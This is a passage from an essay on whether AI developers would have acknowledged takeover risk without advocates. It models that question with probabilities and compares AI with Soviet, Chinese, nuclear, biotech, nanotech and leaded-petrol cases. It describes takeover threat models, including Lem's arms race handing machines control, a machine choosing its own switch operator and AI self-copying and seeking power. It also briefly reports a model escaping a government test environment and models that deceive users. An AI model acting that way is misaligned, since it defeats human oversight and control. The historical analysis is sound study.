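Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, so *ab* is 0.2. Someone who thinks machines alone are unlikely to persuade anyone might set *c* at 0.3. The chance of acknowledgement is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. Someone who thinks machines are very persuasive might set *c* at 0.8, which gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.84. The table adds a case with no advocates and one where they are certain to convince some developers, with *b* still at 0.4.

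| Chance that advocates convince developers (*a*) | Acknowledgement if *c* = 0.3 | Acknowledgement if *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no advocates) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The answer depends more on the column than on the row. In the top row, which is Manheim's world, the chance of acknowledgement is *c*. Two people could therefore agree on everything that Yudkowsky and Bostrom did and still disagree about whether developers would have noticed the danger without them. Manheim thinks *c* is low, at least until it is too late, while the people who credit the machines think it is high.

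The two routes are probably not independent. Hinton and Bengio had heard the argument before the machines alarmed them, so the advocates may have made scientists more likely to be alarmed by the machines. Suppose *c* is 0.8 if the advocates succeed and 0.3 if they don't. The chance of acknowledgement is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.88, if they succeed, and 0.3 if they don't. With even odds of success, the average is 0.59. The advocates therefore raise the chance from 0.30 to 0.59, about twice the gain when the routes were independent. If the routes are dependent in this way, estimating *c* from scientists' reactions in 2023 will also give a figure that is too high for a world without advocates.

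The two routes could also have failed together. If AI had turned out disappointing, the developers whom the advocates convinced would have had little to lead, and nobody would have been persuaded by the machines. This possibility makes the chance that at least one route succeeds lower than the formula gives. The value of *c* is also lower if the field is run by executives whose profits depend on calm, because capable machines are less likely to convince them. It grows with time, because machines improve. A person might reasonably put *c* at 0.1 for acknowledgement by 2015 and 0.8 for acknowledgement by 2030, and much of the disagreement between Manheim and his readers would disappear if they named a date.

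### 1972 as a trial run

Michie's 1972 poll is the closest thing to a real measurement of *c*. At the time, there was no institute, conference series or donor with an interest in takeover, and machines could barely stack blocks. Yet about half of the computer scientists who answered his question called the risk of takeover substantial or worse. If that many saw such a risk when machines were so weak, more people should have seen it once machines were much better, so one might put *c* well above a half.

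There are reasons for a lower estimate. Good had been writing about ultraintelligent machines for more than a decade, and his 1965 paper was on the reading list his friend Michie sent to the participants at Serbelloni. So the field already had an advocate in 1972, though not a movement. There is no sign that most of the people Michie polled had seen that list, and McCarthy's argument about the reward button does not appear in Good's paper, so Good's influence can't explain all of the concern. But Michie also had to raise the question, and most of his respondents never mentioned the subject in public.

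What the poll shows therefore depends on what counts as acknowledgement. It suggests that developers without a movement behind them would have admitted the risk if asked. It is much weaker evidence that they would have raised the risk themselves, and almost no evidence that they would have paid for research into control.

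## What do other countries and other technologies suggest?

Michie's poll is one case of researchers considering takeover with no movement behind them. Other cases can reduce the guesswork about whether takeover might have been ignored. Scientists in the Soviet bloc and China worked on computers away from the influence of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and physicists, biologists and chemists have had to decide how to handle possible dangers from their own inventions.

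### The Soviet bloc and Stanisław Lem

In the early 1950s, Soviet newspapers and journals attacked cybernetics, Wiener's field, as a capitalist pseudoscience. They accused factory owners of wanting machines that would not strike, and generals of wanting machines that would not refuse orders. These critics worried about who would own the machines and assumed the machines would obey.

Cybernetics became respectable in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, and then fashionable. In 1961 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued in a Moscow lecture that a thinking machine was possible in principle. Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, spent much of the decade planning a national network of computers to manage the Soviet economy. Soviet designers seem to have said little in public about losing control of such systems. But Glushkov needed the state's approval for his network,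 and a public warning could have sounded like criticism of the state, so we can't infer much from their silence about what they believed.

The clearest warning came from the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. In his 1959 novel *The Investigation*, a character explains how an arms race could put machines in charge. Once weapons can hardly be improved, each side improves its command instead, by building a computer to plan strategy. A computer that looks ten moves ahead beats one that looks eight ahead, so both sides keep building bigger ones. A bigger computer needs more information and begins to decide matters such as how much steel to produce. Debating the computer's requests could give the other side a lead, so parliaments stop debating them.

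In Lem's account, people hand over control one step at a time because each step is safer than falling behind. No machine rebels or misunderstands its orders. Good, who wrote his first report on the intelligence explosion in the same year, had not explained why people would knowingly do this. McCarthy later argued that nobody would gain from building an uncontrollable AI, even in a conflict. That does not answer Lem, because the rivals in his account never set out to build one.

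Lem returned to the subject in the 1980s in *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, written as a report on a military history published in 2105. It describes how the nuclear arms race led to the "unhumanizing" of warfare, as armies replaced soldiers with swarms of tiny, rather stupid machines. The narrator jokes that he can safely reveal all this because "no one takes anything seriously if it's published". The joke was close to the truth for Lem, since critics long regarded him as a science-fiction writer and most scientists did not think his work deserved a thorough discussion.

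Lem had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in Kraków as a young man, so he did not come up with the idea independently of the West. The Soviet bloc therefore gives us one example of a writer who took Wiener's worry further, but no good evidence that the people building its computers shared it.

### What Chinese scientists and officials have said

Chinese technical experts were discussing catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The concern reached government policy in 2021, when an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, issued ethical norms for AI that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". ChatGPT came out a year later, so impressive chatbots cannot explain the concern. But the binding rules that China adopted in the next two years dealt with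 recommendation algorithms, faked videos and politically sensitive text.

In 2023 leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and China and other governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Singer and colleagues also quote Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award. He told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Yao often works with Western scientists who share this view, but he was speaking at one of the main AI events in China, so he wasn't just telling foreigners what they wanted to hear.

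Chinese regulators described AI takeover in a safety framework in September 2024. They could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later they added that its intelligence might first make a sudden "leap", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a newer framework includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an article saying that after an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slowing down,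 and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Chinese officials have not given takeover a high priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major think tank with ties to the state acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it medium to low because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of a visit to the Shanghai conference, describes regulators as still concerned mainly with politically sensitive content. But the government has taken some practical steps. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and naming "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

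### What Chinese companies have done

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments much like those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. DeepSeek was missing from an expanded version released the following July. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. But weak action is not only a Chinese problem. The same article calls compliance patchy worldwide, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and Europe's Mistral.

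Asia Society found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than as a research priority of their own. But some of their leaders have recently begun to talk about control. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie called AI that improves its own development a critical path to AGI and said it would create new risks for human oversight. Z.ai still wants its next model to be "fully self-training". OpenAI's founders took much the same position in 2015, when they acknowledged the danger and carried on.

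jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. If this is right, it would help to explain how a company can describe self-improving machines calmly, since Good's argument becomes frightening only when the improvement continues far beyond human level.

### How much of the concern came from abroad?

Much of the concern in China came from abroad. Chinese companies modelled their commitments on the Seoul ones, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk framework in 2025, tested models with software from the British government's AI safety institute. The best-known Chinese advocates work closely with Western ones. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao and Xue on its steering committee with Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. Singer and colleagues describe ideas from abroad spreading into a different political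 system, though they think some of the concern also developed within China.

Ordinary readers in China can also find the Western arguments easily. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 Chinese articles and posts about four recent Western essays on advanced AI. It found that 85% described the essays neutrally, and that two of the essays had probably each reached more than a million readers. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although this was a central theme of all four essays. One news service translated almost all of an essay by Amodei but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The researcher thought writers and editors had usually made such cuts themselves. The articles and posts mostly kept the warnings about losing control of AI.

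People who can read the arguments may still not believe them. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (September 2026) reports that warnings of doom seem remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. It describes a simpler response to a rogue AI: pull the plug, shut down the internet and round up whoever was responsible. Good had given a reason to doubt this in 1970, when he imagined a machine that chose who would operate its switch. A sceptical forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, claims that Chinese AI safety forums consist mostly of expatriates and people outside the country repeating Western ideas. But the post covers only forums, while Yao and Xue work mainly through universities and government committees.

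Part of the concern may be home-grown. A government that tries to control what people publish would probably want controllable machines even if none of its officials had read Bostrom. An official who fears criticism of the Party and a scientist who fears extinction can both endorse the phrase "under human control", so their shared endorsement is weak evidence that they believe the same thing.

China is the closest real test of Manheim's scenario, because its AI companies seem mostly to have grown without founders who feared takeover. As he would have predicted, these companies treat safety largely as a set of rules to follow. But Chinese scientists and officials acknowledged the danger only a few years after their Western counterparts, and well before 2028, when safety first looks urgent in his scenario. They might have taken much longer without Western books and colleagues, though we can't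 tell from China's history how much longer.

### Physicists and the burning atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released might make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately. By one account Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, thought all work on the bomb should stop if there were even the slightest chance of this happening.

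The physicists checked whether a bomb could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air by comparing two rates. Fusing nuclei add energy to hot air, while fast-moving electrons radiate energy away. If the air always loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out wherever it begins. Teller and two colleagues set out this comparison in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate much higher than was likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. But they asked for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

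Physicists had probably calculated before the first nuclear test that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* relies on Hans Bethe's recollection in 1991 that they already knew this when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would happen. In 1979 two American physicists calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains, and a bomb as powerful as 20 million megatons of TNT.

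The project's own scientists raised the danger and investigated it despite the war and an enormous budget. But they never had to give anything up, because the answer was reassuring, and they seem to have settled the matter among themselves. In 1946 another physicist, Percy Bridgman, feared that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He warned that the public might turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless about such a risk. After the 1970s, AI researchers had the opposite worry, because talking about a danger seemed more embarrassing than ignoring it.

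### Biologists and the pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, as methods for joining DNA from different species improved, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. Researchers appear to have complied.

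About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They also agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health based its rules on these conclusions in 1976, and relaxed them over the next few years as experience and tests suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

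These biologists reached the fourth degree of seriousness, because they gave up months of work in a competitive field. But the sacrifice was fairly easy to make. They had named particular experiments, so everyone knew what to stop, and they had a way to start again. Few companies had yet invested in the technology. Genentech, the first well-known firm to build its business on it, was founded in 1976. The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2009 had no list of experiments to stop.

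### Drexler and the nanotechnologists

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler promoted the idea of molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He also warned that a machine that copied itself without limit might consume the living world and turn it into what people soon called "grey goo". Joy's essay brought this danger to a much larger audience in 2000.

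In the same year the American government announced a large nanotechnology research programme. Most of the scientists it funded worked on materials, coatings and electronics. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading supporter of the programme, argued that Drexler's machines were chemically impossible, and in 2003 he accused Drexler of frightening children. The word "nanotechnology" came to refer to the funded scientists' work, and Drexler's machines became a subject for outsiders.

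Smalley may have been right about the chemistry. Nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described, so researchers probably lost little by ignoring the warning. But they had a financial reason to want the debate closed before anyone had settled the question, because a frightened public might have turned against the whole programme. They could also say fairly honestly that the danger had little to do with their work, since hardly any of them were trying to build such machines.

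### Makers who denied the harm

The history of leaded petrol shows that knowing about a danger does not guarantee that developers will admit it. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. In 1924, five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Public health experts, including the physician Alice Hamilton, warned that exhaust fumes would poison people in the streets. The companies suspended sales for about a year, until a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next forty years, an industry-funded scientist maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s.

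Tobacco companies behaved much the same way after studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. In both industries, the warnings threatened the main product, and most public warnings came from people the companies did not employ.

### Comparing the conditions

The table compares these cases with AI at three dates.

| Case | Could anyone calculate or test the danger? | Who would pay for caution? | Money already committed | Who gave the warnings |
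|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere, 1942–45 | Yes, by calculation | A wartime project | Very large | Insiders |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, by experiment | The researchers | Mostly grants | Insiders |
| Nanotechnology, about 2000 | Only in part | Funded researchers | Growing fast | Mostly outsiders |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Yes | The makers | Large | Mostly outsiders |
| AI, 1972 | No | A few laboratories | Small | Insiders |
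| AI, 2010 | No | Researchers and a few companies | Modest | Mostly outsiders |
| AI, 2023 | In part | Companies and investors | Very large | Both |

In 1972 AI resembled recombinant DNA in two ways. Insiders such as Minsky and Fredkin had raised the danger, and caution would have required little sacrifice. But nobody could test for takeover with the machines of the time, and there was no particular experiment to stop, so a pause would have made no sense, although research into control might have. These differences make the AI pioneers' inaction seem less careless than a simple comparison with the biologists of 1974 would suggest.

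AI in 2010 was most like nanotechnology. The people warning about AI were mostly outsiders, and researchers could truthfully say they were working on something much narrower. They might have disowned superintelligence as the nanotechnologists disowned Drexler's machines. They failed to, partly because AI kept improving while Drexler's machines never appeared, and partly because some of the people who believed the warnings founded or funded AI companies. AI would probably have kept improving without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but AI companies might not have had founders or funders who believed the warnings.

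By 2023 researchers could test for some warning signs, such as models that deceive their users or get around restrictions. For example, The Straits Times reported that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got past the limits of a British government test environment in August 2026. But nobody could test how a superintelligence would behave. The money at stake made AI look more like leaded petrol, yet the heads of several leading companies signed a statement about extinction. Some of them had believed in the danger before they had anything to sell. Companies also risk less by admitting a future danger than a present one. A petrol company that admitted in 1925 that it was poisoning people would have faced claims from victims, but nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. When a California bill would have exposed AI companies to lawsuits over actual catastrophes, most of the large ones opposed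 it.

These comparisons cannot give us a probability, because they cover only four technologies, all famous, and a different choice might suggest a different pattern. A danger that researchers quietly checked and forgot is unlikely to make any such list. Hindsight also affects how we judge the people involved. Bethe looks sensible because the air did not burn, and Hamilton because lead turned out to be as harmful as she feared. Nobody yet knows how AI will turn out.

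The cases also influenced one another, so we cannot treat them as independent. Lem had read Wiener, Yao signs statements with Bengio, and Joy wrote about AI and nanotechnology in the same essay. The comparisons are more useful for ruling out simple rules. Developers do not always deny a danger, as the biologists show, but they can deny one for decades despite having the evidence, as the petrol companies did.
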